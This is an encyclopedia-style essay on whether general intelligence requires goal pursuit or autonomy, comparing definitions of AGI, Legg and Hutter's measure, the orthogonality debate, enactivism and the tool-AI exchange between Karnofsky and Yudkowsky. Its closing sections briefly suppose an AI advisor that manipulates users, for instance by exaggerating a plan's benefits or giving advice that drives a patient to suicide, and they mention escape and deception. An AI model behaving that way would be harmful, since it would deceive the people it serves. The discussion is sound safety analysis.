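# Whether general intelligence requires autonomous goal pursuit

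## What general intelligence, agency and autonomy mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that a person can, rather than a single job such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in a 1997 article about military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists a few years later (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*). Researchers who use the phrase agree that AGI must have broad abilities, but disagree about whether it must pursue goals. Some hold that a system is generally intelligent only if it does. Others think a system could understand almost everything without having any goals. A third group accepts that this is possible in theory but expects broad ability and goal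 pursuit to arrive together in practice.

Suppose a system could answer any question better than the best human experts, but did nothing unless asked. It would never return to an earlier question by itself, and it would have no projects of its own. People who think of intelligence as understanding would probably call it generally intelligent, since it would come top in any examination, while people who think of intelligence as getting things done might call it a superb reference work. Both groups could agree on every fact about the system, so they disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. But whether anyone could build such a system without giving it goals, and whether it would stay as it is, are empirical questions.

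### The terms

Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks and subjects in which a system performs well, including ones its makers did not build it for. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its outputs because of the outcomes they will bring about. A weather program's forecast of heavy snow may keep thousands of people at home, but this doesn't make the program goal-directed, because it doesn't select the forecast for that effect. An agent is a goal-directed system that can also act on its surroundings.

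A tool produces an output when asked and leaves the choice of action to its user. An oracle, like the system just imagined, only answers questions. A predictor outputs probabilities of observations or statements, given other information. The term "oracle" describes what a system does at its interface and leaves open how it chooses its answers. An oracle may work internally as a predictor, but it could also select whichever answer would most please the questioner, or most often bring the questioner back. It would then be goal-directed even though it only answers questions.

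Everyday usage is looser than this. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". They quote OpenAI, which describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. A program could fit Anthropic's description while working for only five minutes on a task someone gave it.

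Autonomy is the degree to which a system works without human direction, ranging from carrying out given goals unsupervised to setting its own. Either can occur without the other. A thermostat can run unsupervised for years at a temperature someone else chose, while a junior scientist may choose her own research question but need approval for every experiment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the site of Columbia University's Knight Institute, grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. This scale measures supervision regardless of who set the goal.

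In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat autonomy and goal-directedness as two of seven capacities that an agent can have to a greater or lesser extent. They observe that humans currently specify most of the end goals of AI agents, and the systems are free only to form sub-goals and plans. For example, the passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and the car works out how to get there. They add that people and animals also form and revise their end goals, so agency does not require goals to come from an outside source. "Autonomous goal pursuit" can therefore mean pursuing a given goal without supervision or, in a much stronger sense, choosing what to pursue. A system that works all night on a software fault that its user described is autonomous only in the weaker sense.

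### Five systems compared

Five familiar kinds of system show how breadth and goal-directedness can combine. The placings are rough.

| System | Output | Breadth | Goal-directedness | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Probabilities of future weather | Narrow | None | No goal |
| Chess engine | Moves | Narrow | High, within the game | Its designers |
| Language model trained only to predict text | Probabilities of the next word | Broad | None by design; disputed for the text it generates | No goal by design |
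| Chat assistant | Replies to a user | Broad | Some; training favoured replies that scored well | Developer and user |
| Coding agent | Commands, edits and tests over many steps | Broad, strongest in software | High | User; the agent adds sub-goals |

The chess engine and bare language model rows show that breadth and goal-directedness are separate quantities, so a scale of one does not measure the other. The engine compares moves by where they lead and picks the one that most improves its chance of winning, but it can do nothing else. The language model can continue a legal brief or a recipe, but its output is a list of probabilities. Morris and colleagues' grid puts the chess engine Stockfish and the protein predictor AlphaFold in the same cell, "Superhuman Narrow AI". That is fair as a rating of skill, but it doesn't show that Stockfish chooses moves to achieve a result while AlphaFold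 only predicts.

A language model that only predicts text covers a great many subjects, but it appears much weaker on unfamiliar tasks, which breadth as defined above also includes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that such models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of small grid puzzles in which each puzzle has a new rule. Scores rose only once developers had models reason at length before answering. These results do not settle whether the added reasoning counts as goal pursuit.

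Whether a training process pursues a goal is also a separate question from whether the resulting system does. Training a language model is optimisation, in which a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. This does not imply that the finished model aims to reduce that error or anything else. The model maps a stretch of text to probabilities, and that computation need not depend on what the output will cause. But the model could still have goals, because training could select for some internal form of goal pursuit if it happened to produce good scores.

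Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, builds this separation into his formal definitions. He calls the thing that learns an "intelligent system" and the thing it produces a "skill program". In his example, an algorithm that trains networks to play games is the intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is the skill program. Chollet assumes that the intelligent system has the goal of producing skilled programs and explicitly declines to model why it has that goal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, make a similar point about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. They write that AIXI should be compared to a language model's architecture together with its training algorithm, not to a trained model.

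### How published definitions treat the oracle

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The imagined oracle would not qualify, however good its answers, because it is not highly autonomous. The Charter doesn't specify which kind of autonomy it means, but the comparison with human workers suggests the weaker kind, since most employees pursue goals that an employer set. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scores definitions of AGI on whether they make clear that autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded or a matter of degree. He gives the Charter a middling score, arguing that it implies its position on autonomy without stating it. This is hard to reconcile with the Charter's explicit use of "autonomous". A middling score would be easier to defend because "highly"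 has no threshold and "autonomous" has two senses.

OpenAI has not used a single definition of AGI. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which the oracle would easily satisfy. When the chief executive restated the company's mission this year in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he did not define AGI.

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, rate capability and autonomy on separate scales. They rate capability by performance (how well a system does against skilled adults) and generality (over how many tasks), and they treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality. "Competent AGI", the level they think is closest to most earlier uses of the term, means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The autonomy scale has six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert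 and agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which one people use, and they conclude that AGI "is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". The oracle could be a superintelligence on the capability scale, provided it can learn, and a consultant on the autonomy scale, where the AI plays a substantial part but only when a human calls on it. Genewein and colleagues, a later Google DeepMind group, also define AGI by median human performance on most cognitive tasks, with no condition about autonomy.

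*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It draws on the psychology of human intelligence testing to divide this standard into ten abilities worth 10% each, including general knowledge, working memory, visual processing and speed. Planning is one of five components of on-the-spot reasoning, and is defined as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. The tester supplies that goal, so a system could score 100% without ever starting a task on its own. An oracle, which only answers questions, would more likely lose points on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability in 2025, when its total score was 57%.

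Chollet rejects skill as a measure of intelligence, because enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising, with no mention of self-set goals. By this definition, the oracle's intelligence doesn't depend on how much it knows. It is intelligent if it learns new subjects from little data, but if it is a frozen product of enormous training, the intelligence lies in whatever produced it.

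Chollet's research programme has since moved towards agency. He helped design *ARC-AGI-3*, a test made of small video games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the objective by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation lists goal-setting among the four abilities tested, calls it a cornerstone of autonomy, and describes a player that must decide what to aim for. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Those scores do not show that the models set their own goals in the strong sense, because the designers wrote a win condition for every game and the player has to discover it. This is closer to working out what an employer wants from a vague brief than to choosing one's own goals.

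Scores on the same page do suggest that solving puzzles on request and working out how to play an unexplained game are different abilities. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on its harder successor, but 2.55% on the games. Smaller models are weaker in many respects, so the gap may not come from a difference in goal pursuit.

### Three claims

Arguments about goals and general intelligence often conflate three claims. The definitional claim is that pursuing goals is part of what "intelligence" means. The acquisition claim is that a system can gain general ability only by pursuing goals. The practical claim is that the general systems people actually build will pursue goals. The last two are about general ability, meaning breadth as defined above, because if they were about "intelligence", they would follow from the definitional claim.

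Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. If predicting text were enough to produce an oracle that could answer any question, and companies sold only oracles, the acquisition and practical claims would be false. The definitional claim could still be true, but it would only mean that the oracle shouldn't be called "intelligent".

Suppose that nobody can learn enough by reading, and that a learner has to run experiments and seek out what it does not know. Engineers then copy the resulting knowledge into an oracle that never experiments, and people readily call the oracle intelligent. In this case only the acquisition claim is true. The practical claim is false only of the systems that people go on to use, though, because a goal-pursuing learner existed for a while in the laboratory.

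Or suppose that reading is enough and that an oracle can be called intelligent, but customers pay for finished work rather than advice. Companies then train their broad systems to pursue tasks, and only the practical claim is true.

Different evidence bears on each claim. A famous version of the definitional claim is Legg and Hutter's summary of some 70 definitions, which describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". No experiment could refute this definition, so arguments about it should address whether it identifies something useful.

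The acquisition claim is about learning, so experiments can provide evidence about it. Chai and Railton come close to making this claim when they call agency a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent. When an agent acts on an expectation and the outcome contradicts it, the agent can learn something a passive observer might never learn. They cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and, according to its developers, got better as they removed human input. This is good evidence that acting is a powerful way to learn a game, but weaker evidence that acting is the only way to acquire broad abilities. Chai and Railton themselves describe today's AI agents as resting on models that learned from exposure to large amounts of data.

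The practical claim depends on what developers train and what users buy, as well as on what happens inside very capable systems. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd argues that AI with less than human breadth will remain a tool, whereas a system that can do almost everything a human can do "could act as an independent agent". But a system that could act as an agent might not do so. The oracle knows enough to tell someone how to run a company, but it does not run one. The practical claim therefore needs a further premise, either that people will choose to use such systems as agents or that the systems will become agents without anyone choosing it.

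## The view that intelligence consists in pursuing goals

People who think that pursuing goals is part of what "intelligence" means disagree about what counts as a goal. Some accept any goal, even increasing a number that an engineer has programmed a computer to increase. Others think that a generally intelligent system must also be able to judge its goals and change them. Some biologists and cognitive scientists take the most demanding position, that only a body that has to keep itself alive can have real goals.

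### The ability to achieve goals

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition excludes strength, money and luck. Moving a piano upstairs, for example, takes muscle and a plan, but only the plan draws on intelligence. McCarthy added that intelligence comes in kinds and degrees, so "is this machine intelligent?" has no yes-or-no answer. He would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it did a task impressively by well-understood methods.

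McCarthy's definition is about an ability, and people can have abilities they don't use. A retired surgeon may still be able to operate but have no wish to. Read literally, then, the definition requires an intelligent system to be able to achieve goals but does not require it to have any.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that intelligence requires a goal. In the 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence", and that anything without goals is just "a behaving system". He was discussing language models, and when Patel suggested that predicting the next word was their goal, Sutton answered that this doesn't count because a prediction has no influence on the word that comes next. He seems right that prediction alone is not a goal, since a model that only predicts text, like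 a weather program, does not choose its output for the effect it will have. But this shows that the model is unintelligent only if we already accept that intelligence requires a goal.

Sutton's second argument does not rest on the definition. He says that without a goal, nothing a system does is better or worse than anything else, so there is no truth for it to learn. This is persuasive about choosing what to say in a conversation, where a bare language model has no standard for a good remark, but less persuasive about knowledge. Later in the same interview, Sutton says that the part of a learning agent that predicts the consequences of actions learns from what happened, not from reward. Its predictions are right or wrong whether or not anyone has a use for them, and an oracle's knowledge could be right or wrong in the same way. Sutton does think that an agent has to gather such knowledge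 by acting, but that is the acquisition claim, and evidence about learning has to settle it.

Patel also pointed to a language model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after developers gave such models the goal of solving hard problems. Sutton accepted that these systems can have a goal in mathematics, since people "in some way" give them one, to find a proof. His only reservation was that mathematics differs from the physical world, where a system has to learn what its actions lead to. So his denial applies to models that only predict text, but not obviously to a coding agent of 2026, which edits a program, runs the tests and edits again until they pass.

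Sutton's more recent remarks are milder. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode, he called having a goal "a central part of the mind", and the episode's summary reports that he rates language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. It is hard to see how something could have a quarter of intelligence while lacking its essence. Sutton also took a milder view in a 2016 piece, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. He asks there whether a thermostat has a goal and, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand it that way. By this test, whether a language model has a goal depends partly on what the observer is trying to explain.

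"Reward is enough", a 2021 paper that Sutton wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, goes further and proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. For example, a squirrel that seeks food has to recognise nuts, control its limbs, remember where it buried the nuts and allow for other squirrels that might steal them. The four researchers suggest that perception, memory, social understanding and even language could all arise from maximising one simple reward in a rich enough environment. Sutton had already said in an interview published by AIhub that whatever has a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

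"Reward Is Enough" claims that maximising reward in a rich world is sufficient for general intelligence, not that it is necessary, so something else might produce it too. Silver and his colleagues argue that learning to predict cannot be enough, because predictions do not determine which action an agent should take. That is correct, but it counts against a predictor only if general intelligence requires choosing actions. The squirrel example also does not show how long the process would take. Evolution needed a very long time and a great many animals, and the paper offers no guarantee that an artificial agent would learn quickly.

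### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most exact statement of the idea is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began by looking for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with an environment. Most mention some kind of success, which implies a goal, and most stress learning, which implies that the individual does not know the environment in advance. A 1921 definition equated intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it. Legg and Hutter thought this too weak, because a library might then qualify. They wanted knowledge to count only if a system could use it for some purpose.

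They also wrote that something might be intelligent without having any objective, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence".

A tester cannot explain a task to a dog in words, so the tester rewards the dog for doing the right thing. Legg and Hutter treat machines in the same way. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's score is:

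Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, represented by its policy: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
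- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter weight the environments because there are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. They also wanted the weights to reward agents for following Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits what the agent has seen.

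Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of one, two and three bits and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two gets 0.5 overall. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × 0.875, or 0.525. The generalist's lead is small because the simplest environment has more than half of the total weight. If it scored 0.55 in each environment, it would get about 0.48 and lose. A specialist that scores 1 in only the most complex environment would get 0.125. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the crude program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

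Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still use it in 2026 to explain what "more intelligent" means beyond the human level, but say that they do not apply it literally. They add that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present or future human interest.

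The measure has two limits as support for the view that intelligence consists in pursuing goals. First, the environment supplies the reward, so an agent could get the highest possible score without ever choosing a goal. AIXI, the ideal learning agent, gets this score, and its aim is always to collect as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. Ben Goertzel's variant, the "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", which *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) discusses in a critique of such definitions, also does not specify where the goals come from. Second, the formula does not refer to anything inside the agent. Any rule that maps histories to actions has a score, so an impossibly large table of ready-made responses would score as well as an agent that compared outcomes, if both produced the same actions.

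The other limit is that predicting can itself be a rewarded task. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess doesn't affect how the coins land. A predictor that gives the correct probabilities needs only one added rule, "name the most likely number", to play as well as possible. The same is true of any sequence-guessing puzzle, so a good predictor would collect reward in a great many environments.

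A predictor alone would not collect reward in all of Legg and Hutter's example environments. In another of their examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it then slides down and receives sixteen times the reward it would have got for resting in that round. An agent that always takes the larger immediate reward rests forever. A predictor could correctly state what resting and climbing would each lead to, but something else has to compare the two and choose. Legg and Hutter preferred tests in which an agent has to interact with its environment, and they criticised one rival proposal because its environments were passive: "Succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator". They did not dismiss prediction, however, and observed in the same paper that a program able to predict human dialogue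 extremely well could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They also reported the criticism that such a program might not easily become a general-purpose AI.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes a similar division, starting from prediction. After comparing six definitions, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency, Chen finds that the ability to predict explains a great deal and is practical to test, but does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. This describes an animal reasonably well, but with an oracle the two parts can belong to different parties, because the oracle predicts and the person who asked benefits.

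### Judging and revising goals

None of these definitions requires a system to consider whether its goal is good, which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think is part of general intelligence. Their 2022 paper, "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality", is about the standard argument that AI could threaten human survival. The argument's first claim is that AI may become so much more intelligent than humans that people lose control of it. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

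Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis and the claim that AI will surpass people in every respect use "intelligence" in different senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A chess engine has this skill but cannot ask whether chess is worth playing. Surpassing people in every respect requires general intelligence, which includes the human ability to ask whether one's ends are worth pursuing. If the AI is generally intelligent, we cannot assume that it will keep making paperclips without questioning that goal. If it is only instrumentally intelligent, it lacks an important human ability, and the case for a total loss of control is weaker. Müller and Cannon conclude that the standard argument fails on either reading, though they accept that a merely instrumental AI could still do very serious damage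 if people designed or used it badly.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have a good reply, and the mathematician Olle Häggström has answered the paper directly. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system with enough of that skill could reason about ethics as well as about anything else, and it could know every argument against filling the world with paperclips. According to the thesis, understanding those arguments need not change what the system wants, just as an adult may understand exactly why stamp collectors love stamps and still have no interest in them.

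Müller and Cannon's argument depends on what standard a system would use to judge its own goals. If it judges one goal by another, as a student does when she gives up law for medicine because she wants to help people, a deeper goal survives the revision, and the thesis applies to that goal. If it judges all of its goals at once, it needs a standard that is not one of them. Some philosophers believe that there are moral truths which any rational being would act on once it understood them. That would save the argument, but it is a substantial and disputed claim about ethics that does not follow from calling intelligence "general".

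People may revise their ends because being able to do so is useful in a changing world. Chai and Railton suggest that the more of an animal's responses are wired in, including its goals, the less flexibly it can adapt when circumstances change. This explanation fits the defenders' reply, because such flexibility is useful by a standard the animal did not choose, such as surviving and having offspring.

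AI systems of 2026 can do some of what Müller and Cannon describe. A chat assistant will point out that a user's plan defeats its own purpose, discuss whether a career is worth having, and refuse some requests. Artificial systems can therefore do more than find means to a given end. But developers trained in the standards by which an assistant objects or refuses, so its behaviour is weak evidence that reasoning about goals leads a system to choose new ones. The ability to evaluate goals is different from a tendency to change one's own goals as a result, and only the ability is clearly a matter of intelligence.

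### Goals from a living body

A third group thinks that even a system that revised its goals would not have goals of its own unless it were alive, or organised very much like a living thing. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke set out the case in "Enactive artificial intelligence" (2009). Enactivism is the theory that minds arise from what organisms do to keep themselves going. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reach a related conclusion about general intelligence in "How Organisms Come to Know the World" (2022). One can put the two papers together as a single argument:

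1. A system has goals of its own only if things can go well or badly for the system itself.
2. Things go well or badly for a system itself only if it continually produces and maintains itself, and would otherwise fall apart.
3. Existing AI systems, including robots, do not produce and maintain themselves.
4. So whatever goals they have belong to their designers and users.
5. General intelligence requires goals of one's own, because only these allow a system to pick out what matters in a situation that nobody foresaw.
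6. So existing AI systems are not generally intelligent, and more of the same will not make them so.

The first four steps follow Froese and Ziemke. They accept that a robot with a body and sensors improves on a disembodied program, but they think a system must also meet two conditions. It must generate its own identity, as a cell does when its chemistry produces the membrane that contains that chemistry. It must also regulate its dealings with the world to stay within the limits of survival. When a robot returns to its charger because its battery is low, an engineer has decided what "low" means. If the battery runs flat, someone can recharge the robot and it will work as before, whereas a bacterium that runs out of food dies and cannot be restarted. Froese and Ziemke offered the two conditions as design principles for people who want to build an artificial mind, and did not conclude that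 building one is impossible.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's reason for step 5 concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. A robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block it has been using as a paperweight needs to see that the block could also crack a shell. They argue that nobody can list all the possible uses of an engine block, and that no procedure can deduce the next use from the earlier ones. They conclude that only organisms can find really new uses, because an algorithm works within possibilities that someone has defined beforehand.

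Even if nobody can list all the uses of an object, it does not seem to follow that no algorithm can find new ones. Mathematicians have proved that no program can list all the true statements of arithmetic and only those, yet programs continue to prove new ones. To find a new use for an object, a system needs a way to generate candidates and a way to check them, such as a simulation or an experiment, but it does not need the complete list.

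Steps 1 and 2 are harder to refute, because they are partly about what "a goal of its own" means. One objection is that animals did not choose their goals either. Natural selection gave them hunger, much as a developer gives a program its reward. Enactivists can answer that the bacterium, unlike the robot, must succeed now to keep existing, wherever its goal came from. But people could build a program that must succeed to keep existing, such as one that has to earn money to pay for its own computing and that its host permanently deletes when the money runs out. This program would arguably meet one of Froese and Ziemke's conditions but fail the other, because it would not make its own parts. It is difficult to say why making its own parts should affect how well the program solves an unfamiliar problem.

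Chai and Railton do not limit agency to living things. They see little reason to deny some agency to either a sponge larva that swims towards light or a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. But they think that in nature intelligence could emerge only together with the agency that sustained it, since the earliest agents had to solve the problems of staying alive and reproducing. If so, every naturally intelligent creature has a body to look after, but it does not follow that every intelligent thing must have one. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) believes that scaling up present systems will not by itself produce general intelligence, but accepts a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it, not merely because humans, the only example available for study, happen to have it. The argument from living bodies has not yet shown that any general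 intelligence would need a body to look after.

If step 5 is right, however, systems without bodies to maintain should fail where nobody has defined the possibilities for them. Results from 2026 mostly count against this prediction. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that include an AI-proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, written out for the proof checker Lean, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let a user gain forbidden privileges. The Linux flaws are especially relevant because a security flaw is a use for code that its programmers never had in mind, so finding one is much like seeing that a paperweight will open a coconut. The unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3, which the best models now finish almost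 without loss, also test whether a player can work out for itself what matters.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that software and video games are closed worlds, in which every possible move is a string of symbols, and that the uses of physical objects are not like this. That is a fair reservation, since none of these results involves handling unfamiliar objects. But it narrows their argument from a limit on general intelligence to a limit on acting in the physical world, which much of what people call intellectual work does not require. Defenders could instead drop the prediction and say only that machines, however capable, do not care about what they do. They may be right, but that is a claim about whose goals the machines are pursuing, and it no longer implies any limit on ability.

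Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* in which four philosophers and computer scientists conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist today. Sutton and the enactivists would dispute those standards more than the systems' performance.

### The flawless question-answerer

The oracle is a useful test for all of these views. It is very intelligent by McCarthy's definition, because anyone with a goal can ask it how to proceed and then needs to supply only labor and money, which were never part of the computation. Its intelligence is also easy to observe, by asking it something, and would have enormous practical consequences, contrary to Legg and Hutter's remark that intelligence without an objective would be unobservable. They could say that answering correctly is the oracle's objective, but then almost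 any useful program has a goal.

The oracle's score on their measure depends on how the tester connects it. Suppose that at every step the tester asks, "Which action would lead to the most reward from here?" and takes the action the oracle gives. Together they would come close to the highest possible score. Sutton could say that only the pair is intelligent, because the pair has a goal and the oracle alone has none. But the tester only repeats one question, and a few lines of code could replace it. Those lines might make the system much more dangerous, but it would be strange if they also made it intelligent, since the oracle already had all the understanding without them.

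It is less clear whether the oracle would count as generally intelligent on Müller and Cannon's view. It could assess any goal that a user described, probably better than the user could. But it has no goals of its own to revise, so it would exercise the capacity that they regard as the mark of general intelligence only on other people's behalf. The oracle qualifies if what matters is the quality of the judgement, but not if what matters is governing one's own conduct by that judgement. The second criterion would also exclude a wise adviser who never followed her own advice.

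Froese and Ziemke's view implies that the oracle has no goals and that its answers mean something only to the people who read them. Good answers, however many it gave, would not count against this view. They could count against the views of Sutton and of Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman. Sutton told Patel that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so he would expect an oracle that had stopped learning to make mistakes about the particulars of a user's job. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would expect it to fail when a user with a coconut and an engine block asked for a use that nobody had thought of. If it kept answering such questions well, they would have to withdraw the claim that only organisms can find new uses for things.

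## The view that a general system can remain a tool

Some writers argue that developers could build something close to the oracle, so far a thought experiment, because ordinary software already separates working out a plan from carrying it out. The best-known version of this argument dates from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe. Karnofsky's second objection to its work was that its researchers assumed any AGI would be an agent. People had often referred him to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro for an argument that AGI would have goals, but the paper defined AI as a system with goals and so assumed what Karnofsky disputed.

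### Reporting an action and carrying it out

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program plans routes better than most people can, but it doesn't drive the car, and tricking the driver into accepting a route wouldn't improve that route's score.

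He then described two programs, a tool and an agent, that both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. The tool tells the user what A is, what it would probably cause, and which other actions scored well, while the agent carries out A. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can have the program report its results instead of acting on them, and that nearly all existing software allows this. IBM's Watson answered aloud when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

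Karnofsky's tool therefore contains a planner and does more than predict. It also differs from an agent locked in a box and allowed only to talk, which is how he thought the institute imagined an oracle. His tool would have no motive to escape or deceive, because nothing in it chooses what to display based on the effect the display will have.

He answered the objections he expected. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and explain why. If people used the tool to improve its own code, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Someone who built an agent anyway to gain power quickly would probably ignore theories of safe design too, so the remedy would be security measures.

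### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He mainly argued that a general tool would be harder to build safely than an English description makes it sound. He did not claim that one was impossible, and he allowed that it might be the best design.

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code that score every possible action and report the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can do this for a hard problem. Even with a Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A real tool would have to search selectively, so its answer would depend on which plans the search could easily generate as well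 as on their scores. To outdo people on such problems, it might have to do original research and write its own programs.

This directly answers Karnofsky, whose case for safety relies on the first step being a plain calculation. It means the first step is much less like looking up a route, but it doesn't show that the search must have aims of its own, since a program can invent and test a thousand algorithms and then stop.

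The user also has to decide whether to accept the result. If someone asks a chess computer why a move is good, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to work out whether the protein will even fold as predicted. They then have to trust the search that produced the plan, so their approval adds little protection.

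This seems to be Yudkowsky's best point, although it matters more when a system's output is harder to test. A chemist can make the protein and try it on cells without following the reasoning behind it, and a proof checker can confirm a proof even if the search that found it was strange. Nobody can test a thirty-year plan for a national economy in the same way. Even the protein could pass every laboratory test and still cause harm that appears only years later.

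Developers might respond by requiring the program to choose plans and explanations that people understand. Yudkowsky warned that this creates new problems, using an example adapted from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will inevitably die soon. The patient believes it and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. Karnofsky could fairly object that his tool's fixed display routine doesn't select messages by their effects. But a fixed routine may be unable to explain a plan that is too complicated for its user, and a routine that adapts its explanations needs some standard for judging them.

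Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offers a partial solution. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, distinguishes two standards for choosing advice:

- the expected result of giving the advice, which includes the chance that the client follows it;
- the expected result if the client follows the advice.

Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client follows it, plan B is worth 6, and ignoring either is worth nothing. The client would follow A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.9. If the system scores each plan by the expected result of recommending it, A scores 3 and B scores 5.4, so it recommends B. It could also raise A's score by exaggerating A's benefits, which would make the client more likely to follow it. If the system scores each plan by its value when followed, it recommends A, and persuading the client doesn't change the score.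 This removes one incentive for manipulation, but developers still have to train the system to score plans this way. Drexler expected competition to favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them.

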